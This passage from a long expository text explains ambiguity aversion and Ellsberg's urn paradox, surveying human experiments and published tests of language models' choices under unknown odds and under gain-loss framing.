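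With stakes small enough for utility to be proportional to money, the maxmin agent would pay at most 25 cents for a $1 ticket on yellow and about 58 cents for one on not-yellow. These prices add up to about 83 cents instead of $1, so they would be incoherent under de Finetti's method, which treats them as probabilities. Every measure in the agent's set is additive, but the prices fall a sixth short because the agent is cautious and uses a different measure for each ticket. Non-additive betting prices can therefore reflect an ambiguity attitude.

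This agent is also safe from the simple Dutch book, which requires the agent to buy and sell at the same price. When it sells a ticket, its worst case is a high chance that the ticket pays, so it asks at least 42 cents for the yellow ticket and 75 cents for the other. Nobody can profit for certain by buying both tickets from it at those prices, or by selling both to it for 83 cents. It also values the two tickets together at exactly $1, since holding both removes the uncertainty.

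The lower probabilities of an event and its complement never add up to more than 1. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the event happens and another pays $1 if it doesn't. If an agent's buying prices for the two tickets total more than $1, caution about unknown odds can't explain it. The agent may like ambiguity, or its prices may be inconsistent.

### What a test must exclude

An agent that sets P(yellow) at 1/3 may choose the known odds twice merely to break ties. A small bonus on the ambiguous bets rules this out, for example if yellow and red-or-black pay $101 while the other two bets still pay $100. An agent with coherent probabilities then chooses red only if P(yellow) is below 1/3, because otherwise yellow pays more with at least the same probability. But if P(yellow) is below 1/3, red-or-black is more likely to win than black-or-yellow and also pays more, so a coherent agent cannot choose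 the known odds twice. The maxmin agent would choose them twice until the bonus reached about $14, if its utility is proportional to money. The size of the bonus therefore determines the weakest aversion the test can detect.

A single choice can show that someone isn't acting on coherent probabilities, if the options include a bet on every ambiguous colour. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) considers an urn like Ellsberg's in which a bet on either of the two ambiguous colours pays slightly more than a bet on red. Red has a probability of 1/3 and the other two colours have a combined probability of 2/3, so at least one of them is as likely as red or more likely. Anyone with coherent probabilities would therefore prefer a bet on that colour to a bet on red.

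Another weakness of two-urn tests is that pessimism about one colour can look like ambiguity aversion. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, the other holds 100 in unknown proportions, and the bet pays only on red. Someone who suspects that the organisers put few red balls in the second urn might set P(red) there at 0.4, and would rightly choose the first. This belief is coherent and implies a probability of 0.6 for black, so the same person should choose the second urn when black wins. Testing both colours therefore separates pessimism from ambiguity aversion.

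Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, combined both repairs in one design. Their known urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and their ambiguous urn held 100 balls, each green or yellow. Participants could bet on white, green or yellow for the same prize. At least one of green and yellow must have a probability of at least 1/2, so no coherent beliefs justify betting on white, which has a probability of 49%.

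Matching probabilities measure the strength of the attitude. The matching probability of an event E, written m(E), is the switching point described in the previous section: the known chance of a prize that a person finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if E happens. A simple ambiguity index compares an event with its complement:

b = 1 − m(E) − m(not E)

A positive b indicates ambiguity aversion and a negative b indicates ambiguity seeking. For yellow and not-yellow, the agents discussed so far would give these results:

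| Agent | m(yellow) | m(not yellow) | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, P(yellow) = 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Coherent but pessimistic, P(yellow) = 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Maxmin | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.167 |
| Smooth | 0.328 | 0.664 | 0.008 |

The pessimist and the maxmin agent value a bet on yellow equally and differ only in how they value a bet on its complement. Under alpha-maxmin, the index b equals (2α − 1) times the width of the range of probabilities. A small index can therefore mean either that the agent considers a narrow range of probabilities or that it is nearly neutral toward ambiguity.

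An index of zero doesn't guarantee coherence either, so a full test has to compare several events. A person might give each of three colours a matching probability of 0.4 and each pair of colours 0.6. Then b is zero for every colour and its complement, but the three colours' probabilities add up to 1.2. Such a person reacts too weakly to differences in likelihood but has no general dislike of unknown odds.

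The payment method can also hide ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one at random, which lets participants hedge. If the same draw settles both bets and each choice is equally likely to be paid, someone who picks yellow in one Ellsberg choice and red-or-black in the other wins with probability 1/2 whichever colour comes up. The two ambiguous bets together therefore carry no ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li in which random payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion.

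### How people choose

Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 40 experiments on Ellsberg's problems and found that, on average, the experiments classified slightly more than half of their participants as ambiguity averse. Weber and Tan (2012) found typical choice shares in *Ambiguity aversion in a delay analogue of the Ellsberg Paradox*, where they gave the three-colour problem to 179 American undergraduates with hypothetical prizes. According to Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, 59.78% of these students chose red over yellow, and 71.51% chose yellow-or-black over red-or-black.

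These percentages describe each choice separately, so the share of students who made both choices could be anywhere from about 31% to 60%. Weber and Tan offered no bonus and no option to express indifference, so some students may have been choosing between options they liked equally. But the students rated the strength of their preferences from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.8 when they chose known odds. Few people would rate their preferences that strongly if they were mostly indifferent.

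The researchers then replaced the unknown odds with unknown delivery times. In one version, a parcel travels from Town A through Town B to Town C. The first service takes nine days to reach C but an unknown time to reach B. The second takes exactly five days to reach B, then hands the parcel to the first service for the rest of the journey. Students chose the second service more often when they were waiting in B, where its delivery time was known, than in C, where it was not. But the students who favoured known odds were no more likely than others to favour known delivery times. Both measures were unreliable, so this is only weak evidence that the two attitudes are unrelated.

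In these problems, caution could explain the choices, because the unknown odds might be worse than the known ones. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, removed that possibility. Participants won $3 if two balls, drawn with replacement from the same urn, had the same colour. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)²

This probability is exactly 1/2 for an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls, and more for any other mix. An urn of unknown composition therefore can't be worse than the known one, and is better unless it is evenly split.

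Among 708 participants from a representative US sample, 54.9% still valued a simple 50–50 bet above the ambiguous two-ball bet, and 44.6% preferred drawing two balls from the evenly split urn to drawing two from the ambiguous urn. The average values were 118 cents for the simple bet, 110 cents for two balls from the evenly split urn and 101 cents for two from the ambiguous urn. About half of the 17-cent gap between the simple bet and the ambiguous bet is therefore present even when the two-ball bet involves no ambiguity, and that half probably reflects a dislike of the more complicated bet.

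Jabarian and Lazarus also tested whether participants understood the problem. In one group, 147 of 179 people gave values consistent with a more uneven urn being better, yet the group avoided the ambiguous urn as much as the others did. Another group valued two draws from one unknown urn almost the same as one draw from each of two separate unknown urns. With separate urns, the chance of winning can fall below 1/2, so standard ambiguity aversion would justify caution. Some participants may have treated the single urn as if its contents could change between draws.

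Kuzmics and colleagues reached a similar result with their urns of 49 white balls and 100 green or yellow ones. Before betting, participants would see two balls drawn from the ambiguous urn, with replacement. They had to state in advance how they would bet after each of the four possible sequences. Betting on white after both mixed sequences gives a 49% chance of winning in those cases. A better plan is to bet on green after green-yellow and on yellow after yellow-green. The two sequences are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so if the share of green balls is ω, the chance of winning after a mixed sequence is

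1/2 × ω + 1/2 × (1 − ω) = 1/2.

This plan beats white for every possible urn that contains both colours. Maxmin, Choquet and smooth agents would all avoid a plan that is worse in this way, but 18 of the 27 participants chose one. The other nine made choices that fit expected utility, and nobody made a choice that only ambiguity aversion could explain. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing inferior plans runs from 46% to 83%. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with these models as descriptions of why people avoid unknown odds.

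The portfolio experiment described earlier, in which 154 people divided money among three assets, better shows how strong ambiguity aversion is. Dembo and colleagues fitted an alpha-maxmin formula in which each of the two unknown probabilities can range from 0 to 2/3. An α of 1/2 is the same as expected utility with equal probabilities. The best-fitting value was slightly above 1/2 on average and below 0.65 for nearly everyone. On this scale, the maxmin agent in the urn example has an α of 0.625, which would place it among the most ambiguity-averse in the sample.

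Alpha-maxmin explained the choices of 42.9% of participants better than probabilistic sophistication did, probabilistic sophistication was better for 44.8%, and the two tied for 12.3%. Models with several probability measures are flexible enough to fit almost any data better, so the researchers also simulated people who use a single measure but make random errors. Allowing several measures improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, which suggests that some real participants responded to ambiguity. But the real participants' choices fitted expected utility about as well as those of 168 people in a similar experiment where all the odds were known.

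These findings are compatible with the higher rates in the survey. An experiment that counts choices classifies people as ambiguity averse even if their preference is slight, whereas the portfolio experiment measures how much that preference changes the way they divide their money.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is irrational

Defenders of ambiguity aversion argue that evidence is sometimes too limited to support a single probability. The description of the urn doesn't specify the proportion of yellow to black balls, so a person who sets P(yellow) at exactly 1/3 claims more precision than the evidence supports. On this view, the Ellsberg choices are a reasonable response to ignorance. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories of beliefs that no single probability measure can express.

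Critics reply that such preferences can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose the maxmin agent holds a $1 ticket on red-or-black, worth 7/12 to it. It pays 5 cents to swap it for a ticket on yellow-or-black, worth 2/3. Someone then draws a ball and reveals only whether it is black. If the ball is black, both tickets pay $1 and the agent has wasted 5 cents. If it isn't, the agent updates each of its measures, and P(yellow) now ranges from 3/7 to 5/9 and P(red) from 4/9 to 4/7. Red's worst case (4/9) is better than yellow's (3/7), so the agent pays another cent to get its original ticket back. Either way, it ends up worse off than if it had never traded.

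An agent that foresees the second exchange can avoid the loss by refusing the first, but then it forgoes a ticket it prefers. Siniscalchi describes another solution, by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, which restricts the set of measures so that plans stay consistent as information arrives. An agent that has a single probability measure, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility does not have this problem. How much the problem counts against ambiguity aversion depends on whether rationality requires consistency across a sequence of choices or only within each one.

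Human ambiguity aversion may also be a mistake rather than a considered attitude. Chen argues that people are usually wise to refuse bets against someone who knows more, but that they misapply this rule when an experimenter has filled the urn. To test this, Chen replaced the ambiguous urn with the choices of fellow participants, each of whom sent the others one of two symbols. In 14 of 16 sessions, with 418 participants in total, more people preferred to bet on a symbol than on a fair coin. But they tended to bet on the symbol they had sent, so many may have believed that it was the more popular one. A coherent agent with that belief would also choose the symbol. Oechssler and Roomets used a mechanical device to fill their urn and still found ambiguity aversion, about as often as in their comparison test with a strategic source of ambiguity.

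One way to test whether a choice is a mistake is to see whether people change it once they understand the problem. According to Chen, 80% of participants in a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky still made the ambiguity-averse choices after receiving advice about Ellsberg's paradox. However, Jabarian and Lazarus report that explanatory videos reduced the number of inferior choices in an earlier version of the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues. The two experiments involved different choices. A person can defend the original Ellsberg choices by pointing to the worst case, but that defence fails when the ambiguous option is at least as good for every possible urn.

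## What Ellsberg tests on language models have found

In the published Ellsberg experiments, language models favour bets with known odds, usually more consistently than people do. But none of these experiments paid a bonus on the ambiguous bet or let the model say it was indifferent. The models may therefore have had coherent probabilities and used the known odds to break a tie. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

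### GPT-4 and the three-colour urn

In an early test published in 2024, Nobandegani and colleagues gave GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613, temperature 0) two kinds of Allais problem and Ellsberg's 90-ball urn problem. They don't report how many times they ran each question, but they say every choice was more frequent than chance at p < .01, which requires at least seven runs.

The first Allais problem offers a choice between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400. A second version adds the same 66% chance of $2,400 to both gambles, so the second gamble becomes a certain $2,400. Expected utility therefore requires the same choice in both versions. In the human experiment used for comparison, 83% of people chose the $2,500 gamble in the first version, but only 18% did in the second. GPT-4 chose it in both. It was also consistent on the earlier problem with prizes of $3,000 and $4,000, where it chose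 the $4,000 gamble whether or not the alternative was certain. Each time, it calculated the expected values and picked the higher one.

In the urn problem, GPT-4 chose red over yellow and then yellow-or-black over red-or-black, as most people do. It explained the first choice by the worst case, in which the urn contains no yellow balls. It justified the second by claiming that yellow-or-black had a higher chance of winning "because the number of winning balls is always 60". But red-or-black wins on every ball that isn't yellow, which is more than 60 balls whenever fewer than 30 of the 90 are yellow. Because of such errors, Nobandegani and colleagues advise caution about interpreting the choices as ambiguity aversion.

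They then added an "invariance principle" to the prompt, an instruction to ignore any event that both options share. Removing black from the second pair of bets turns it into the first pair. GPT-4 now chose red and red-or-black, which is consistent with any probability measure that makes yellow no more likely than red. But it still argued that yellow balls might be scarce, and never estimated how many there were. A maxmin agent, which values each bet by its worst case, would still have chosen yellow-or-black, because its worst case is a two-thirds chance of winning, compared with one third for red-or-black. Once black is removed, the worst cases are one third for red and zero for yellow. GPT-4 applied worst-case reasoning to the bets as they were described, so its choice changed when black was removed.

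GPT-4 stated its choice before its reasons in the original urn questions, but it reasoned first in the Allais problems and in the published answer that uses the invariance principle. A language model writes from beginning to end, so reasons that follow a choice can't have produced it. Reasoning before choosing may also account for part of the reversal. Asking for reasons first, without mentioning any principle, would separate the two effects.

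### Two urns and four model families

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models Ellsberg's two-urn problem. Urn C holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and Urn U holds 100 red or black balls in unknown proportion. The model chose an urn for a $20 bet on red and then, in the same reply, an urn for a $20 bet on black. The researchers collected 100 replies per model at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B chose Urn C for both bets in every reply, which is the ambiguity-averse pattern. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a finding that a median of 59% of participants were ambiguity-averse across the human studies that Oechssler and Roomets reviewed.

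The prompt listed the known urn first both times, so a model that always picked the first option would have produced the same result. The models did not always pick the first option in another question in the study, which asked them to choose between a gamble and a sure amount, once for gains and once for losses. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini always picked the second option for gains and the first for losses, while Llama always picked the second for both. But a model that was indifferent between the urns could still have picked the known one because it was listed first.

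Bini and colleagues also tested a smaller and an older model from each family, for a total of twelve. They analysed the effects of generation and size across six questions about preferences, including the urn problem. After controlling for model family, they found that the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older ones to give the typical human answer, and 23 points less likely to give an answer they classed as rational. Claude 2 mostly gave human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini models were about 17 points more likely than GPT models to give human-like answers. On ten questions about beliefs, such as the effect of sample size, the newer models were 41 points more likely to be right.

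These averages combine ambiguity with loss aversion, impatience and other biases, so they don't show how choices between the urns changed from one generation to the next. The classification is also too strict for the urn problem. Bini and colleagues treat it as irrational to choose the known urn both times, but a model that gives each colour a probability of one half in both urns is indifferent and may choose either urn each time.

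Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by only about 4 percentage points across the twelve models and six questions. The invariance principle had a much larger effect on GPT-4, perhaps because it specified exactly which step to take.

### Reasoning, prize size and emotion

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, and two versions of Olmo3-7B. In a typical question, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. The model won $30 if it drew a red ball from the urn it chose. The researchers varied the prize and the wording, and randomized the order of the options.

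Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a preference that Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger than is typical in humans. The version of Olmo3 trained to follow instructions without extended reasoning chose mostly by position, which made it look neutral. A model that always takes the first option will choose each urn about half the time when the order is random. An even split is therefore poor evidence of coherent probabilities unless the experimenter also checks for position effects.

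Letting models reason before answering made them behave more like expected-value maximizers when the odds were known. Qwen3-4B switched between a sure amount and a gamble almost exactly where their expected values crossed. It also weighted probabilities almost as stated and showed little loss aversion, but it strongly favoured the urn with known odds. Qwen3-8B's results on the urns varied widely depending on whether reasoning was on.

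The result for Qwen3-4B could be a specific dislike of unknown odds, but it could also be an effect of the design. If the model thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, both bets have an expected value of $15. Tak and colleagues let models answer "Indifferent" in their tests of the axioms of expected utility, but the urn prompt required them to choose exactly one option, so an expected-value maximizer would have to break the tie. This matters more for models that follow expected value more closely.

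A second weakness of the design is that only red wins in the sample question, so the choices could also reflect a belief that the unknown urn contains fewer red balls than black.

Tak and colleagues cite human studies in which people favour known odds more strongly as the prize grows, and less strongly when they are sad. They tested the effect of sadness on Qwen3-4B in two ways. Telling the model to act like a sad person made it choose the known urn slightly more often, the opposite of the human result. Adding a vector associated with sadness to the model's activations made it choose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large. Adding a sadness vector also reduced known-urn choices in the reasoning version of Olmo3. But the emotion vectors made choices somewhat less consistent with the axioms. More random answers would also bring the share of known-urn choices closer to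 50%, so the models may have become noisier rather than more neutral about ambiguity.

### Gambles with graded ambiguity

Helzner (2026), in *From Insurance to Urns*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices among 30 urn gambles that paid between $0 and $3. The gambles came in three tiers:

- Eight gambles stated the number of balls of every colour. In one, an urn of 100 balls held 40 red, 30 blue, 20 green and 10 white.
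- Twelve gave limits for some colours. In one, an urn of 90 balls held 30 red, at least 15 black and at least 15 yellow.
- Ten gave the number of balls for only one colour and described the rest as an unknown mixture, as in Ellsberg's urn.

Each model made 1,500 choices, facing 100 decision problems in three orders at each of five temperatures. Helzner estimated α, which measures how reliably a model chooses the option with the highest expected utility. According to *Prior Calibration, Model Checks, and the Per-LLM Ellsberg Results* (2026), the estimate for GPT-4o fell from about 114 at a temperature of 0 to 54 at 1.5. For Claude, it varied between 55 and 88 with no clear trend.

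Helzner states that the study "does not test ambiguity aversion". The statistical model assigns every gamble a single set of probabilities, and the estimates combine all three tiers. If a model of the GPT or Claude family avoided ambiguous gambles, the analysis could attribute this to a belief that those gambles rarely pay well. The analysis also estimates outcome probabilities separately for each gamble, so it does not impose the requirement that Ellsberg's choices violate, which is that the implied probabilities of the colours add up across bets on the same urn. Helzner explains that this kind of statistical model has the wrong form for a test of ambiguity aversion. A suitable one would have to separate the effects of ambiguity from those of expected utility, for example by allowing a set of probability measures or adding a parameter for ambiguity attitudes. Comparing the three tiers would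 be a useful first step, which Helzner lists as a priority for future work.

### Which results count against a single probability measure

The experiments differ in which innocent explanations they exclude:

| | Bets | Excludes pessimism about one colour | Excludes ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobandegani and colleagues | Both pairs on the three-colour urn | Yes | No |
| Bini and colleagues | Two urns, both colours | Yes | No |
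| Tak and colleagues | Two urns, red only in the sample question | No | No |
| Helzner | 30 gambles in three tiers | Not designed to test this | Not designed to test this |

None of these results rules out a single probability measure. Those of Nobandegani and colleagues and of Bini and colleagues come closest, because no coherent beliefs could explain the models' preferences if those preferences were strict.

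The replies were too consistent for random tie-breaking, but a fixed tie-breaking rule could explain them. A model that chose at random each time would pick the known urn for both colours in only a quarter of its replies, while one that always took the known urn when two bets seemed equal would do so in all 100. GPT-4 also wrote that yellow-or-black had a higher chance of winning, which is better evidence of a strict preference because it means the bets were not equal. But that claim rested on a mistake about the number of winning balls, and GPT-4 wrote it after making its choice.

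The prompts in these tests all forced a choice, so none could distinguish a preference for known odds from the lack of any preference. Helzner describes an interpretation by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which a person facing Ellsberg's urn has no settled ranking of the two bets. On this view, the typical choices violate the assumption that an agent can rank all its options, but not necessarily the sure-thing principle.

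The design used by Bini and colleagues would be a proper test if the prize on the unknown urn were $21 instead of $20. With this bonus, as with those described in the previous section, no coherent probabilities could justify choosing the known urn twice. We have found no Ellsberg test of a language model that uses such a bonus.

### Whether the models recite a famous puzzle

Ellsberg's problem appears in many textbooks and papers, often together with the typical human answers. Nobandegani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have seen their examples in training. They suggest testing models on new versions that researchers have first tried on people. Bini and colleagues also stayed close to the classic problem. Tak and colleagues changed the prizes and the wording, but a model could still easily recognize the two urns of red and black balls.

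However, language models do not give the typical human answer to every famous problem, which suggests that they are not simply repeating such answers. GPT-4 did not choose as people do in the Allais problems. In the Linda problem, many people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. All four large models in the study by Bini and colleagues always avoided this error, known as the conjunction fallacy.

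Memory remains a possible explanation. A model may have learned both how people answer a problem and what experts say about those answers. Textbooks present the usual answer to the Linda problem as a mistake, while Ellsberg and others have defended the typical urn choices as reasonable. A model that repeats the best-regarded answer could therefore avoid the Linda error and still choose the urn with known proportions.

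An experimenter could find out by disguising the problem, for example by replacing the urns with two suppliers, one with a record of delivering exactly half its orders on time and the other with no record. The bets would have the same structure but none of the familiar words. The model's beliefs about real suppliers would also affect its choices, so the test would have to include bets on late delivery as well as on prompt delivery. No Ellsberg test on language models that disguises the problem in this way has turned up. Helzner's gambles are mostly new, but they still involve urns and coloured balls.

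### Why models might favour known odds

Language models may have learned the preference from human text, which would explain why they favor the known urn but not why they choose it so uniformly. A model that had learned to choose the known urn with a probability of 0.59, the median human rate, would choose it only about 67% of the time at the sampling temperature of 0.5 that Bini and colleagues used (0.59² / (0.59² + 0.41²)). Four models chose it 100 times out of 100, so they must have learned something much stronger than the human split, such as a rule about which answer is best.

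Models could learn such a rule from training that comes after the initial learning from text. Bini and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, makes newer models answer questions about preferences more like people do. Raters may well favour answers that sound careful, such as "choose the option with known odds".

But general training towards caution does not fit the other results well. GPT-4 chose the riskier gambles in the Allais problems. The four large models in the study by Bini and colleagues also differed on a 50–50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. GPT-4 and Llama always accepted it, while Claude turned it down in 66% of replies and Gemini in 88%. Yet all four chose the known urn every time. If caution explains that choice, it must be caution about missing information, largely separate from the models' attitude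 to losing money. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would test this directly. The two versions of Olmo3 don't settle the question because one did not respond to the task.

The third explanation, worst-case reasoning, appears explicitly in GPT-4's answers and correctly predicts both of its original choices. But GPT-4 gave its reasons only after choosing, and the reply format that Bini and colleagues required also put the choice first. In both experiments, the written reasons may be justifications for an answer the model had already given. Models that reason before answering would provide better evidence, especially if an experimenter removed the worst-case argument from the reasoning and checked whether the choice changed.

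A simpler rule, choosing known odds out of habit, could produce the same behaviour. Kuzmics and colleagues redesigned the Ellsberg experiment so that standard models of ambiguity aversion rule out the usual choice, and found that people made it about as often as in ordinary versions. This suggests that some people follow the habit even when it gives them a worse chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Running the redesigned experiment on language models would show whether they do too.

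Tests with possible losses or small chances of winning could help show whether a model is imitating people or reasoning from the worst case. People often prefer unknown odds in these situations. A model that imitates them should therefore switch to the unknown urn, while one that considers only the worst case should stay with the known urn, since the unknown urn might make the loss certain or the win impossible. No such test on language models has been found either.

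### Uncertainty outside the urn

Outside urn experiments, most real decisions also involve unknown odds. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accepted or declined contracts whose profit depended on whether they would succeed at a task, and nobody could tell them the true odds. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported, and the fitted utility functions showed risk aversion in every model.

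Some of that risk aversion could be ambiguity aversion. A model might report a 60% chance of success and then decline a contract because it is unsure of that figure, which the analysis would record as risk aversion. To separate the two, an experimenter could offer the same model an otherwise identical contract that pays with a stated 60% chance. If the model accepted this contract but declined the one that depended on its own success, its attitude to risk could not explain the difference. The experiment would also need contracts that pay when the model fails, because otherwise a model that reports a higher chance of success than it actually estimates would look ambiguity averse.

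*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) compares lotteries whose odds are given in words with lotteries whose odds are given as percentages. The study varied the percentage until the model switched from one to the other. The results for some of the phrases were:

| | Almost certain | Highly likely | Likely | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 97.5% | 70.8% | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 61.3% | 45.7% | 3.6% |
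| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 56.0% | 41.8% | 36.3% |

These switching points resemble matching probabilities, but vague wording differs from unknown odds. GPT-5-Mini may take "likely" to mean about 50%, or it may take it to mean 70% and value the bet less because the figure is imprecise. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by also finding the switching point for a bet that pays if the "likely" event does not happen. If the two switching points added up to less than 100%, the model would be discounting the vague bets. Some answers were errors, such as when Qwen2.5-7B preferred a 15% chance of $100 to an option described as "extremely certain" to win $100.

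*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), the newest relevant work, covers nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It finds the sure amount that a model values as much as a gamble, and from this calculates how much the model would give up to avoid risk. The same method would measure any ambiguity aversion in dollars if it were applied to a known urn and an unknown one, with bets on both colours. Ties would no longer matter, because an indifferent model would value both urns equally.

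Such a test could also follow Dembo and colleagues, who compared portfolio choices made with some odds unknown, taken from an earlier experiment by Ahn and colleagues, with choices made with all odds known. A language model could divide money among the three assets many times under both conditions, and any systematic difference would measure the effect of ambiguity on its choices. No adequate test of ambiguity aversion has turned up for the models of late 2026, so it is not known whether they share the older models' preference for known odds.

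## How wording changes choices and stated probabilities

Language models often choose differently when the same options are worded differently, even when the prompt states all the odds. Savage's theory does not allow this, because it identifies an act by its outcomes, not its description.

### Framing outcomes and framing events

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of a framing effect in 1981. In it, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the certain option. But when the same programmes are described by how many people die, so that 400 die for certain under the first and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies, people tend to choose the gamble.

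A single probability measure can explain both choices. Suppose a person judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, as in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, and values a gain of x lives at √x and a loss of x lives at −√x. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the certain option is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble √600/3, or about 8.2. When they are described as lives lost, the certain option is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −(2/3)√600, or about −16.3. The person uses a probability of one third both times, but values the outcomes differently because the wording moves the reference point.

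Describing an event differently can instead change how likely it seems. An agent might act as if a treatment had a 0.6 probability of success after reading that it succeeds 60% of the time, but a 0.5 probability after reading that it fails 40% of the time. No probability measure gives one event two values, so this kind of framing effect is direct evidence against coherent probabilities. Both kinds violate the rule that equivalent descriptions should be treated the same. Other ways to vary a description include negating the event, splitting it into cases and adding an irrelevant note to a forecasting question.

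### Lives saved and lives lost

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026), Chandramouli and Gernand tested outcome framing on four topics: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each topic put 600 units, such as people or hectares, at risk. The safe option saved a third of them, and the risky option saved either all or none of them. Two topics were originally framed as gains and two as losses, so the researchers also wrote a version of each in the opposite frame.

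The six models made 11,519 choices in total. Before choosing, a model could open up to zero, two, three or four of seven information cards, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The framing gap is the number of percentage points by which a model chose the safe option more often when the scenario spoke of gains than when it spoke of losses. These are the results for the original and mirrored scenarios, without paraphrases:

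| | Safe choices without cards (gain / loss) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

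Every model had a large gap without cards, and 17 of the 18 gaps with cards were smaller. But the cards may have narrowed the gap without making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, for example by giving it side effects or a later start. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so these details could narrow the gap only by making them choose it more often under loss wording. Some cards also described outcomes as saved and others as lost, which exposed the models to both frames.

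The prompt format changed too, because a model with cards first chose what to read, then answered in a second turn. Comparing two cards with four avoids this problem. From two cards to four, the gap shrank in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the exact wording. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original wording and two paraphrases. With cards, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak problem that used the wording "400 people will die for certain". This version closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem, so the models may have reproduced a pattern from their training data.

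The two outbreak versions may also not be fully equivalent. "200 people are saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. Under that interpretation, there is good reason for a model to choose the safe option in the gain version. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites experiments by Mandel in which the effect in humans largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for how people interpret such numbers.

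Two of the topics, the fund and the wildfire, also involved ambiguity, because they gave the chance of success only as a range from 10% to 50%. At the midpoint of 30%, the gamble keeps 180 units on average, compared with 200 for the safe option. Ambiguity aversion alone could not produce the gap between frames, since each frame included both topics. But if a model chooses unknown odds more often for losses, as people tend to, it would gamble more in the loss versions, and the gaps in the table would reflect both this tendency and the effect of wording.

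Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students. Those who opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 points less often in the loss scenarios. However, the students saw each topic in only one frame and saw the loss scenarios last, so topic or fatigue could explain the difference.

All six models were older ones, and they answered without reasoning first.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

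Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that they fell into two groups. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were sensitive to gain-loss framing and to the order of the options. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not. The researchers used three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
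|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 and 32.6 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The loss versions replaced each prize with a loss of the same size. The researchers also varied the order, the presentation of the odds and the explanation requested, for a total of 324 questions. They asked each model every question ten times. When the odds were stated, the choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes its average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for 360 human participants. Even so, the people were less sensitive to framing than the conversational models.

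This experiment measures something different from the outbreak problem, because losing 100 is not another description of winning 100. If p is the rate at which a model chooses a given option, its frame consistency is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

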